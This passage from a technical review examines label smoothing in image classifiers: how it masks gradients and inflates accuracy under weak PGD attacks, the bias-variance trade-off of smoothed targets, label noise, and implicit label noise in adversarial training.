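Fu and colleagues tested a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, with heavier smoothing. They first trained networks with many values of α and attacked each with PGD-20. Accuracy under attack rose markedly once α passed 0.3 and peaked at about 75% when α was 0.9, compared with 0% for hard labels. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, almost eight points above that of an adversarially trained network. They then varied the attack while keeping the budget at 8/255.

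| Attack | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, step ε/5 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD-20, step ε/10 | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD-40, step ε/20 | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD-20 on the margin loss | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| MultiTargeted: 18 restarts, each aimed at a different wrong class | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD: 100 steps of self-tuned size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| ODI: 20 restarts from starting points chosen to vary the logits | 0.15% | 49.1% |

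Going from 10 steps to 20 weakened the attack on the smoothed network because each step was half as long. This is consistent with the 1,000-step result of Summers and Dinneen, who kept the step size fixed and only added steps. Changing the loss function alone made hardly any difference. Larger steps and new starting points brought the smoothed network's accuracy close to zero, while the adversarially trained network stayed within about three points of its PGD-10 score throughout.

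The starting point also mattered for the C&W attack, which Fu and colleagues ran with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.8% when the search began at the original image and 8.5% when it began at a completely black image. The adversarially trained network scored 43.1% and 42.1% from the same two starting points.

Fu and colleagues crafted PGD examples on an ordinary hard-label network and tested the smoothed network on them. It classified only 8.2% correctly, yet its accuracy was 74.8% under PGD-20 with its own gradients. An attacker with full access to the smoothed network could also use the examples from the hard-label network, so the best full-access attack must be at least as strong as that one. PGD-20 was therefore weaker because the smoothed network's gradients were misleading.

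Results on transferred attacks conflict, however. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made against an ordinary network. The two studies used different networks and attack settings, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The 66.7% result doesn't show that smoothing makes a network robust, because 1,000-step PGD reduced the same smoothed network to 7.2%. Fu and colleagues still suggest smoothing as a defense that takes little compute, for cases that need only a low level of protection. The conflicting results weigh against that use, because an attacker may be able to defeat the smoothed network by training an ordinary one and transferring examples from it.

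### Why the gradients mislead

A network trained with label smoothing can have a decision boundary close to an image while its gradients point an attack in a different direction.

1. Smoothing makes the logit gap small. For ten classes and α = 0.9, the formula for the best gap gives ln 2.11, or about 0.75. Fu and colleagues measured logits between about −0.08 and 0.7 in such a network, compared with −5 to 15 under hard labels.
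2. A small logit gap doesn't move the boundary. Suppose an image has a logit gap of 10 and a gradient gap of 400. The linear estimate puts the boundary at 10/400 = 0.025, inside a budget of 8/255, which is 0.031. Dividing every logit by 20 gives 0.5/20, which is 0.025 again.
3. Training pulls the logits of all training images in a class toward the same few values. Near those images the logits hardly change, so the loss is almost flat. Naseer and colleagues argue that this smoothness extends only a short way from the data and that large regions of adversarial examples remain beyond it.
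4. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient moves every pixel value by a full step. On an almost flat surface, that sign depends on small local bumps in the loss. An attack with short steps climbs the nearest bump and stays there.
5. The network still classifies the resulting image correctly, so the test counts it as robust. A longer step, another starting point or a direction taken from a different network can carry the image past the bump and over the boundary.

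The first two steps follow from the mathematics, but the third and fourth are less certain. Fu and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why smoothing has this effect, as do Summers and Dinneen. Naseer and colleagues offer a proof sketch, which assumes that smoothing always weakens the gradient on each logit. This assumption fails when the network is already more confident than its target, because smoothing can then make the gradient larger.

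### Imbalanced gradients

A more specific explanation comes from the gradient of the margin loss. An attacker can change a prediction by raising the strongest wrong logit, z_max, or lowering the correct one, z_y, and the margin loss gradient is the sum of the gradients for these two aims. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) describes the case where the two gradients point in opposite directions and one is much larger.

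The example has a single input value, x = 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. At x = 0, moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, while moving left raises the wrong logit only gradually. Adding the two effects gives a move to the right, so the attack ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct, although it would have succeeded at −2.

Smoothing can produce this imbalance because it trains the network to give all wrong classes the same logit. This tends to flatten the gradients of the wrong logits, so the gradient of the correct logit dominates. Ma and colleagues designed an attack, Margin Decomposition, that uses only one of the margin loss's two terms for its first 20 steps and then switches to the full loss. It runs several restarts, alternating which term it uses first. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on unperturbed images with a smoothing parameter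 of 0.5. Smoothing raised its accuracy from 26.4% to 48.1% under FGSM and from 0% to 10.9% under PGD. Under Margin Decomposition, accuracy was 0% with and without smoothing.

Fu and colleagues consider imbalance too broad an explanation. In their experiments, new starting points improved the attack most, followed by larger steps, and changes to the loss function helped least. The success of Margin Decomposition doesn't show which explanation is right, because the attack changes all three. Its step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and Ma and colleagues themselves interpret its first stage as a search for a better starting point. Under either explanation, the decision boundary was already close to the inputs when weaker attacks failed to reach it.

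### Reading a gain under PGD

Gradient masking of this kind can go undetected by the usual checks. Two of these checks are whether multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones, and whether attacks with full access to the model succeed more often than those transferred from another model. Naseer and colleagues found that two defenses with heavy smoothing generally passed such checks, although stronger attacks sharply lowered their accuracy.

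They also trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples, each computed after a large random change to the image. Increasing the smoothing alone raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to about 75%. The masking effect became much smaller when they trained with a ten-step attack instead of FGSM. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial examples push images toward particular wrong classes, which works against equal logits for all the wrong classes.

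Label smoothing can inflate PGD accuracy even when it is combined with adversarial training. When Ma and colleagues added smoothing to PGD adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.7% to 44.5%. A gain under PGD that shrinks under AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack is therefore not evidence of robustness. Even an ordinary adversarially trained network loses a few points under a stricter test, so the fair comparison is between the smoothed network's lowest accuracy under any attack and that of its hard-label counterpart. By that measure, smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, despite the 5.9-point gain under PGD.

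## Why is a uniform target biased?

If 100 people looked at a blurred picture of an animal, 70 might call it a cat, 25 a dog and 5 a deer. The true label distribution η(x), which is the probability of each class given the input x, would then be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for these classes. A training set usually has only one label per image, called a hard label, which is in effect a random draw from η(x). One draw describes an ambiguous image badly, but over many similar images the draws average out to η(x), so hard labels are an unbiased estimate of it. Smoothed labels are biased because they add the same small share of "truck" to every picture of a cat, and collecting more pictures doesn't remove this bias.

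### What a network learns from unlimited data

Suppose the training set contained endless images like x. Their hard labels would average to η(x), and their smoothed labels would average to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^{\mathrm{LS}}\mid x\big] = (1-\alpha)\,\eta(x)+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the average loss on these images equals the loss against the average target, and that loss is lowest when the prediction matches the average target. A network with enough data and capacity therefore learns the smoothed distribution instead of η(x). For class k, its error is

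$$(1-\alpha)\,\eta_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}-\eta_k=\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{K}-\eta_k\Big)$$

Smoothing lowers class probabilities above 1/K and raises those below it. The error is zero for every class only if η is uniform, meaning the image contains no information about its class. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the blurred animal's probabilities change as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Each of the seven others |
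|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| What the network learns | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Error | −0.12 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Anyone who knows α can undo this distortion by subtracting α/K from each output and dividing by 1 − α. However, Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, point out that the corrected numbers need not be valid probabilities. In this example they could range from −0.025 to 1.225. They instead apply the smoothing formula to both the network's output and the label during training, so the two distortions cancel and the output estimates η(x) directly. This version doesn't limit the logits, and it performed better than ordinary smoothing in their neural network experiment. They conclude that limiting the logits, the usual explanation for why smoothing helps, hurts.

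### The order of the classes doesn't change

Smoothing multiplies the gap between any two class probabilities by 1 − α. In the example, the cat's lead over the dog shrinks from 0.45 to 0.36. Since every gap shrinks by the same factor, the order of the classes stays the same as long as α is below 1.

*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020) reaches the same result by treating smoothing as random relabeling. With ten classes and α = 0.2, smoothing is equivalent on average to replacing each hard label with a random other class 18% of the time. The most probable class remains the most probable as long as this replacement probability is below (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten.

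Smoothing therefore makes an ideal classifier's probabilities wrong but doesn't affect its accuracy, because the classifier still picks the most probable class. The bias can reduce accuracy only in combination with something else. A real network has finite data and has to estimate the probabilities of a new image from those of other images, so a distorted target for one image can affect the prediction for another. The network may also lack the capacity to represent the smoothed distribution, and its best approximation may then have a different decision boundary. In adversarial training, the inner attack also changes the image and may change its correct target.

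Limited capacity doesn't always make smoothing harmful. Yamasaki and Tanaka theoretically compared their corrected version of smoothing with hard labels. More smoothing made the estimates less precise for the same amount of data when the model could represent η(x) exactly, but more robust to the mismatch when it couldn't.

### Trading bias for variance

The main argument for accepting some bias comes from research on knowledge distillation. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) ask why a student network learns better from a teacher's probabilities than from hard labels. They first consider an ideal teacher that supplies η(x) itself. Training on η(x) and training on hard labels both give an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data. But the hard-label estimate usually varies more from one training set to the next, because it also depends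 on which label each image happened to get.

Menon and colleagues tested this on an artificial two-class problem for which they knew η(x). With few training samples, logistic regression was noticeably more accurate when trained on the true probabilities than when trained on hard labels. The difference shrank as the number of samples increased.

A real teacher only approximates η(x). For a target q(x), let R̃ be the training loss of a fixed model on N images, R its expected loss on new data, and ℓ(x) the list of its losses for each possible label. Menon and colleagues prove that

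$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[q(x)^{\top}\ell(x)\big]+C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(x)-\eta(x)\rVert\Big)^2$$

where C is a constant. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second depends on how far the target is from η(x), and it combines the target's bias with its variance. A good teacher therefore needs good probabilities, which isn't the same as high accuracy.

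Menon and colleagues supported this with two experiments. In the first, they made a teacher's probabilities too extreme or too flat without changing its accuracy, and its students did best when the probabilities were undistorted. In the second, they trained teachers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but the 14-layer teacher had the best probabilities and produced the most accurate student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the conclusion that the best teacher is not necessarily the most accurate one.

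Menon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to label smoothing. Mixing in the uniform distribution adds bias, but it also multiplies the random part of the label by 1 − α, which lowers the variance. Smoothing can therefore help if the bias isn't too large.

### How much smoothing is best for one image

The passage gives no formula for the best α, but for squared error one follows in a few lines. Write e for the hard label and u for the uniform distribution. The smoothed target then misses η by

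$$q^{\mathrm{LS}}-\eta=(1-\alpha)(e-\eta)+\alpha(u-\eta)$$

The first part averages to zero over the random label, so the cross term disappears when the expression is squared and averaged:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q^{\mathrm{LS}}-\eta\rVert^2=(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2B,\qquad V=1-\lVert\eta\rVert^2,\quad B=\lVert\eta\rVert^2-\frac{1}{K}$$

The hard label's error, V, is all variance, and the uniform distribution's error, B, is all bias. The smoothed label's total error is lowest at α = V/(V + B), where it equals VB/(V + B). Smoothing gives a lower error than the hard label when α is below twice this value and a higher error when α is above it.

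For the blurred animal, V is 0.445 and B is 0.455, so the best α is about 0.49. The table compares this image with a clear picture of a cat and with an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, again for ten classes.

| Image | Best α | Error of the hard label | Error at α = 0.2 | Error at the best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Blurred: cat 0.70, dog 0.25, deer 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.445 | 0.303 | 0.225 |
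| Cat 0.50, dog 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.500 | 0.336 | 0.222 |

Smoothing with α = 0.2 cuts the error by about a third for the two ambiguous images and more than doubles it for the clear one. Even the best α removes only about half of the hard label's error for the blurred animal.

These values of α are too high for most training sets, because a network learns from many similar images. If n images share the same η, the variance of their average label is V/n, but the bias stays the same. The best α is then V/(V + nB). For the blurred animal, it falls from 0.49 with one image to 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. The bound of Menon and colleagues doesn't capture this effect for hard labels, because its second term doesn't shrink with N even though the randomness of hard labels averages out. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose.

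Add-λ smoothing, an older method from language modeling, smooths less as data accumulate. It is used in n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it by counting what followed them in a body of text. The method adds a constant λ to each count, including those of words that never occurred. With K possible words and n observations, this gives the uniform distribution a weight of Kλ/(n + Kλ), which falls as n grows. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) proves a formal connection between add-λ smoothing and label smoothing in n-gram models. Label smoothing for image classifiers usually keeps α fixed however much data there is.

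A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the ideal teacher's lower variance follows directly from a standard law of probability, and that Menon and colleagues don't explain why it should make the student more accurate. The objection applies especially to label smoothing. If ten copies of an image have six "cat" labels and four "dog" labels, the average target favors "cat" before and after smoothing. Smoothing can change the decision only through how a network generalizes from some images to others.

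### When some labels are wrong

Labels can vary because annotators make mistakes, as well as because images are ambiguous. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) relates smoothing to loss correction, a family of methods that adjust the training loss for label errors. It does so while noting that smoothing is equivalent to adding more random errors, and so ought to make the problem worse. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) summarizes their explanation as saying that smoothing corrects some labels and shrinks the network's weights. Lukasik and colleagues also find that smoothing a teacher's labels helps its student when the data are noisy, although Müller and colleagues had found the opposite on clean data.

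Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, report that the benefit disappears when too many labels are wrong. Suppose each label has a probability ρ of being replaced by a random other class. The labels then average to

$$(1-s)\,\eta+\frac{s}{K},\qquad s=\frac{\rho K}{K-1}$$

This is the smoothing formula with s in place of α, so the errors have already smoothed the average target. Removing that bias requires a negative α, equal to −s/(1 − s). With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, s is 0.44 and the required α is −0.8. The target becomes 1.72 for the annotated class and −0.08 for each other class. For images that are certainly cats, these targets average to 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class.

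Wei and colleagues prove a more general version. If α₀ is the best smoothing amount for clean labels, the best amount for noisy ones is (α₀ − s)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below α₀ and negative when s is above it. With α₀ = 0.2 and ten classes, it turns negative once more than 18% of the labels are wrong. They then added random label errors to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and recorded the best test accuracy that each method reached.

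| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Hard labels | Positive α | Negative α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.2% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 46.6% |

The results follow the predicted direction, but they don't confirm the exact threshold. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the best positive and negative values of α both averaged 88.9% across runs in Wei and colleagues' experiments. With clean labels, α = 0.4 and α = −0.4 both beat hard labels, which is hard to explain with a theory that has a single best α. Methods designed for noisy labels can also do much better, and the best one in the comparison reached 88.9% with 60% wrong labels.

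Negative smoothing is also harder to train with. With a negative target, the loss on a single image can fall without limit as the network pushes a wrong class's probability toward zero. On a small dataset with clean labels, Wei and colleagues recorded an average loss of −333 at α = −0.67. They found that it helps to train on hard labels first and switch to negative smoothing later. For CIFAR, they trained both from scratch and from a model pretrained on hard labels, and reported the better result.

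The squared-error calculation suggests that the choice between positive and negative smoothing also depends on the amount of data. For an image that is certainly a cat, with 40% wrong labels and ten classes, the best α varies with the number of labels available for images like it:

| Labels for similar images | 1 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best α | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.47 | −0.80 |

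A higher error rate makes a single label less trustworthy, so α should rise. When there are many labels, their average makes the true class clear, but the errors have flattened that average. Whether positive or negative smoothing works better may therefore depend on how far a network can pool the labels of different images.

### Two kinds of uniformity

Label smoothing is uniform in two ways. It gives every wrong class the same probability, and it uses the same α for every image. The original definition in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* allows any distribution in place of the uniform one, as long as it doesn't depend on the image. For example, using the overall frequency of each class would give the wrong classes different probabilities, but a photograph of a cat and one of a ship would still get the same added probability for "dog". Kudo lists several later methods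 that relax one restriction or the other.

The squared-error formula shows how much error each restriction adds. It also holds for any other fixed distribution r, with B replaced by the squared distance between r and η. Suppose r is a rough guess that the blurred animal is a cat with probability 0.6, a dog with 0.3 and a deer with 0.1. The lowest achievable error then falls from 0.225 to 0.015, but only at an α of about 0.97, where the label gets almost no weight. At α = 0.2, the same guess only lowers the error from 0.303 to 0.285, because most of the error comes from the randomness of the label. A better distribution over the wrong classes therefore reduces the error much more when α is large than when smoothing is mild.

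In a hypothetical dataset where 90% of the images are like the clear cat and 10% are like the blurred animal, hard labels have an average squared error of 0.062. The best fixed α, 0.07, lowers the error to 0.058. Choosing α separately for each image lowers it to 0.040, even when the smoothing is still uniform over the classes.

### Where the bias is largest

Li and colleagues measure the bias of a fixed α by how much it changes the Bayes error rate, which is the error rate of the ideal classifier. At a single input, this error is R(x) = 1 − max η_k(x). If smoothing has a flip probability of a, the error at x changes by

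$$a\,\Big|\,1-\frac{K}{K-1}R(x)\Big|$$

For the blurred animal, R is 0.30 and a is 0.18, so the change is 0.12, which matches the drop in the probability of "cat" in the first table. For the clear cat, the change is 0.178. The bias is therefore largest where the classes barely overlap, and these regions contribute most to the total when they contain many images.

Structural label smoothing, a proposed remedy, uses less smoothing where the classes overlap less, while keeping the average amount of smoothing over the dataset fixed. It divides the training data into clusters and estimates the overlap in each. To do this, it connects all the points with the shortest possible tree of lines and counts the lines that join two different classes.

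Li and colleagues first tested the method on artificial two-class data with 12,000 training samples and 128 features, only 2 of which were informative. As a control, they reversed the assignment, giving the most smoothing to the clusters with the least overlap. Hard labels gave a test error of 24.8%. The ranges below cover five settings of how strongly the smoothing varied between clusters.

| Average flip probability | Same smoothing everywhere | Structural smoothing | Reversed smoothing |
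|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 24.5–24.6% | 24.9–25.7% |
| 0.2 | 25.0% | 24.4–24.7% | 25.3–25.6% |
| 0.3 | 25.7% | 24.6–25.0% | 25.4–26.0% |

Reversed smoothing was worse than hard labels in every setting. So with a finite training set, badly placed bias can reduce accuracy even though it never changes the ideal decision. But placing the bias well gave only small gains, which were harder to detect on real images. With batch normalization, a standard technique that stabilizes training, the error rates at a flip probability of 0.2 were as follows:

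| Dataset | Hard labels | Same smoothing everywhere | Structural smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.2% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the differences between the smoothing methods are about as large as the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also chose the setting for structural smoothing after trying each setting once, which slightly favors that method.

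They also looked for training images that had at least one adversarial example within a small distance, using a network trained without smoothing. Clusters with more estimated class overlap contained more of these images, with correlations of 0.77 on SVHN, 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100. Small perturbations therefore tend to succeed more often where the correct label is less certain.

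## How does an attack change the correct soft target?

Hard labels average out to the true label distribution η(x) only if each label belongs to the image that the network trains on. In adversarial training, the attack changes the clean image x to x′ = x + δ, but the network trains on x′ with the label an annotator gave x. If the attack has moved the image toward another class, the correct soft target is η(x′), so the hard label is biased too, and label smoothing might correct some of that error instead of adding to it.

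### Label noise without wrong labels

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, call this mismatch implicit label noise. They define the true label distribution as the one a group of experts would give. They assume that the labels of clean images follow this distribution, and that for most clean images one class has probability close to 1.

In their account, an attack lowers the probability of the most probable class but doesn't change which class that is. For example, it might move a picture from 98% cat and 2% dog to 80% cat and 20% dog. When they inspected perturbed versions of the most ambiguous training images, the images still matched their labels but looked slightly more ambiguous. They also cite a measurement that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least about 50/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance, well above the usual attack budget of 8/255.

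They measure the shift by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-q_k|$$

which is 0.18 in this example. They then prove that the probability of a mismatch between the assigned label and the true label of the perturbed image is at least this large:

$$\Pr(\text{assigned}\neq\text{true}\mid x')\ \ge\ \mathrm{TV}\big(\eta(x),\eta(x')\big)$$

For example, suppose there are 100 copies of the perturbed picture. The labels copied from the clean picture are 98 "cat" and 2 "dog", but the experts would now give 80 "cat" and 20 "dog". However the two sets of labels are paired, at most 80 "cat" labels and 2 "dog" labels can match, so at least 18 copies have mismatched labels. The inequality is a standard result in probability and requires no assumptions about the attack or the network. But calculating its value requires knowing η(x′), which no dataset records.

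### Why the mismatch grows with the budget

To bring in the budget, Dong and colleagues consider an ideal attack, which lowers the true probability of the annotated class as far as ε allows. A real attack can only lower the current network's estimate of that probability. For a small budget, the drop is roughly ε times the slope of the true probability at x, with a correction for curvature. They further assume that for nearly certain images this slope is proportional to 1 − max η_k(x), and they check that this holds when each class is a normal distribution. The lower bound on the noise is then

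$$\text{noise}\ \propto\ \varepsilon\,\big(1-\max_k \eta_k(x)\big)$$

The mismatch grows with the attack budget, and it grows faster for images that were already somewhat ambiguous. At the same small budget, the bound is ten times as high for an image that is 90% cat as for one that is 99% cat.

A two-class example shows the extent to which the proportionality holds. The probability of "cat" is a softmax of two logits, and the attack reduces the "cat" logit's lead over the other by an amount proportional to the budget.

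| Reduction in the cat's lead | Image that starts at 0.99 | Image that starts at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 makes the first image lose almost six times as much probability. The second image has become a dog, so its label now names the wrong class, which the theory assumes doesn't happen. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more label noise at larger budgets, but it cannot predict how much more at 16/255 than at 8/255.

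### The link to robust overfitting

When some labels are wrong in ordinary training, test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Dong and colleagues ran adversarial training for 1,000 passes through the data, several times the usual length, and found the same pattern in large enough networks. They conclude that robust overfitting is the rising part of the curve, and that implicit label noise may cause it.

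They tested this with a series of experiments on CIFAR-10, mostly with a WideResNet-28-5 and 5,000 randomly chosen training images.

| What they changed | Effect on double descent |
|---|---|
| Training budget | Absent at 0, and more severe as the budget grows |
| Number of PGD steps, at 4/255 | Little effect, except in a very small network |
| Quality of the training images | More severe as quality falls |
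| Fixed adversarial changes to the images, then ordinary training | Appears |
| Fixed Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, then ordinary training | No significant double descent |

An attack can be made stronger with a larger budget or with more steps. In the first two rows, a larger budget made overfitting worse, but more steps at the same budget did not. Dong and colleagues explain that extra steps lower the probability of the correct class only slightly further. At a budget of about 4/255, the second minimum in test error was as low as the first or lower, so longer training could reverse the rise in test error. The effect of the budget agrees with the later results in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

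The experiment on image quality is harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues estimated each image's quality by training a robust network ten times and averaging the probability it gave to the clean image's annotated class. A low average may mean that the image is ambiguous, but it may also mean that the image is unusual or mislabeled. The result is therefore equally consistent with the theory and with the view that hard images cause overfitting for some other reason.

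The experiment with fixed adversarial changes is stronger evidence because it removes the constantly changing attack. Dong and colleagues perturbed the images once, using a network that was already robust, kept the original labels and then trained a new network in the ordinary way. Double descent appeared even though nobody had added wrong labels. Gaussian noise didn't produce it, even when the noise lowered a classifier's accuracy as much as an attack does, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

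Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the true labels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise is almost always at right angles to the directions in which real images differ, and roughly speaking it doesn't favor any class. This argument is less convincing at 80/255, since noise that heavy could easily make a photograph harder for a person to recognize.

### Does the cat look any less like a cat?

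One objection to this definition of the true distribution is that a person usually sees the same animal before and after an attack at 8/255. If the experts would label both pictures alike, then η(x′) equals η(x), the lower bound is zero, and there is no label noise that could serve as an explanation.

Dong and colleagues answer that adversarial examples often fool networks with quite different architectures, so the changes aren't just quirks of one network, and that earlier researchers found features of other classes in them that people can recognize. But fooling other networks doesn't show that people would see the same thing, because the networks may all have learned the same patterns from the same photographs, including patterns that people don't see. A direct test would be to collect many people's labels for perturbed images, like the CIFAR-10H labels for clean ones. Dong and colleagues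 noticed slight ambiguity in the lowest-quality images, but this only hints at what such a test might find.

The correct target can also be defined without asking people. For a perturbed image x′, the target for "cat" is the share of cats among the clean images that could have produced it. For the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255, this share is always 0% or 100%. Two images that are 50/255 apart cannot become the same image when each moves by at most 8/255, since that would take a budget of about 25/255. By this definition the hard labels are correct, and a powerful enough network can fit them. Yu and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on training images, while doing much worse on test images.

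The label-noise account makes most sense if the true distribution is the one supported by features that a network can learn and reuse on new images. An attack may weaken the features that suggest "cat" and strengthen those that suggest "dog", even if a person still sees only a cat. A network can then be certain of "cat" only by memorizing details of that particular image, which doesn't help on test images. The fixed-perturbation experiment and the gap between training and test accuracy are both consistent with this interpretation, although neither rules out changes that people could see. But under this interpretation the correct target depends on the network, so human annotators couldn't supply it. Dong and colleagues say that learning this distribution more accurately during training remains an open problem.

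### Half a cat, in ten classes

Suppose an attack alters a picture that was certainly a cat so that its features support "cat" and "dog" equally. Its label is still "cat", and so is the label of every similar picture. Unlike the random variation in labels considered earlier, this error is the same every time, so more data doesn't reduce it or change the best α.

For a fixed hard label on class y, the smoothed target has the smallest squared error when

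$$\alpha=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(1-\eta_y(x')\big)$$

With ten classes and η_y = 0.5, this is 0.56. The smoothed target then gives "cat" the correct probability, 0.5, and each of the other nine classes 0.056. Any remaining error comes from how smoothing divides the other 0.5 among those nine classes. The table compares three ways the attack might have divided it.

| Where the cat's lost half goes | Squared error, hard label | Squared error, α = 0.56 | Total variation, hard label | Total variation, α = 0.56 |
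|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to dog | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 to dog, 0.1 to deer, 0.1 to frog | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Evenly to all nine | 0.28 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the half of the probability that "cat" lost is spread evenly over the other classes, smoothing removes all the error. If it all goes to "dog", smoothing removes just over half of the squared error and only a ninth of the total variation distance. The hard label's total variation distance is 0.50 in every row because it depends only on how much probability "cat" lost. The lower bound of Dong and colleagues therefore cannot show whether a uniform target would help.

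A uniform target fails because attacks push probability toward particular classes, not simply because ε is large. If the attack moves only 0.1 of the probability from "cat" to "dog", the best α is 0.11 and the squared error falls from 0.020 to 0.009, a reduction of five ninths, as before. A larger ε may increase the error that remains after smoothing, but smoothing with the best α removes the same share of the error as long as all the lost probability goes to one class.

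Using the same α for every image adds another error, as it does for clean images. For the image that lost only 0.1, an α of 0.56 gives a squared error of 0.19, about nine times the hard label's 0.02.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues replace the hard label with the probabilities of a trained classifier. They prove that if the classifier gets the perturbed image right, dividing its logits by a suitable temperature produces a target at least as close to η(x′) as the hard label is. Their proof picks the temperature at which the annotated class has its true probability. Uniform smoothing with the α given above also gives that class its true probability, so the proof applies to it as well and doesn't show that the classifier's probabilities are a better target. They are better only if they divide the remaining probability among the other classes more accurately than an even split does.

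### Where attacks push

The gradient of the loss gives a reason to expect an attack to raise some wrong classes more than others. An attack that uses the hard label changes the pixels in a direction that combines the gradients of all the logits, and the weight on logit k is the predicted probability minus the target, p_k − q_k. If the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "deer", the weights are −0.30, +0.25 and +0.05, and zero for the other seven classes. Raising the dog's logit slightly therefore increases the loss five times as much as raising the deer's by the same amount. If the first step makes "dog" more probable, its weight is even larger at the next step. Unless the deer's logit is much easier to move, the attack favors the wrong class that was already most probable.

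This fits the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that adversarial examples push images toward particular wrong classes. Dong and colleagues built the same assumption into a synthetic dataset by blending each CIFAR-10 image with one from a different class and keeping the original label. All the lost probability then goes to a single class, as in the first row of the table above. Blending is a convenient way to produce images with a known mismatch, but it doesn't test whether adversarial examples concentrate the lost probability in this way.

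Measurements of real networks show more about how uncertain they are than about which classes they confuse. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) compares the entropy of the outputs of a normally trained ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, both on CIFAR-10. Entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is zero for a prediction that puts all probability on one class and 2.30 for a uniform prediction over ten classes.

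| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Low entropy | High on average |
| Perturbed with PGD-10 | Low | High on average |
| Misclassified | Spread fairly evenly from low to high | Relatively high |
| From CIFAR-100, mostly unfamiliar classes | Low | High on average |

They also measured how far an attack moved each network's output distribution, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The ordinary network's output changed drastically, while the robust network's output changed little, even when the attack changed the predicted class.

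The high entropy of a robust network's outputs suggests that a hard label poorly describes what can be inferred about an image from the network's features. But the small divergence between its outputs for clean and perturbed images counts against the idea that each attack shifts the correct target a long way. If the outputs reflect what the features support, most of the uncertainty was already present for the clean image. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because adversarial training itself pushes a network to make these outputs similar.

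Entropy also doesn't show which classes receive the probability. A prediction of half cat and half dog has an entropy of 0.69, and so does one that gives "cat" 0.865 and each of the other nine classes 0.015. The second prediction is the smoothed label at α = 0.15, so label smoothing would be a perfect target in that case but a poor one in the first. Telling the cases apart would require measuring which wrong classes gain probability when an attack changes pictures of cats.

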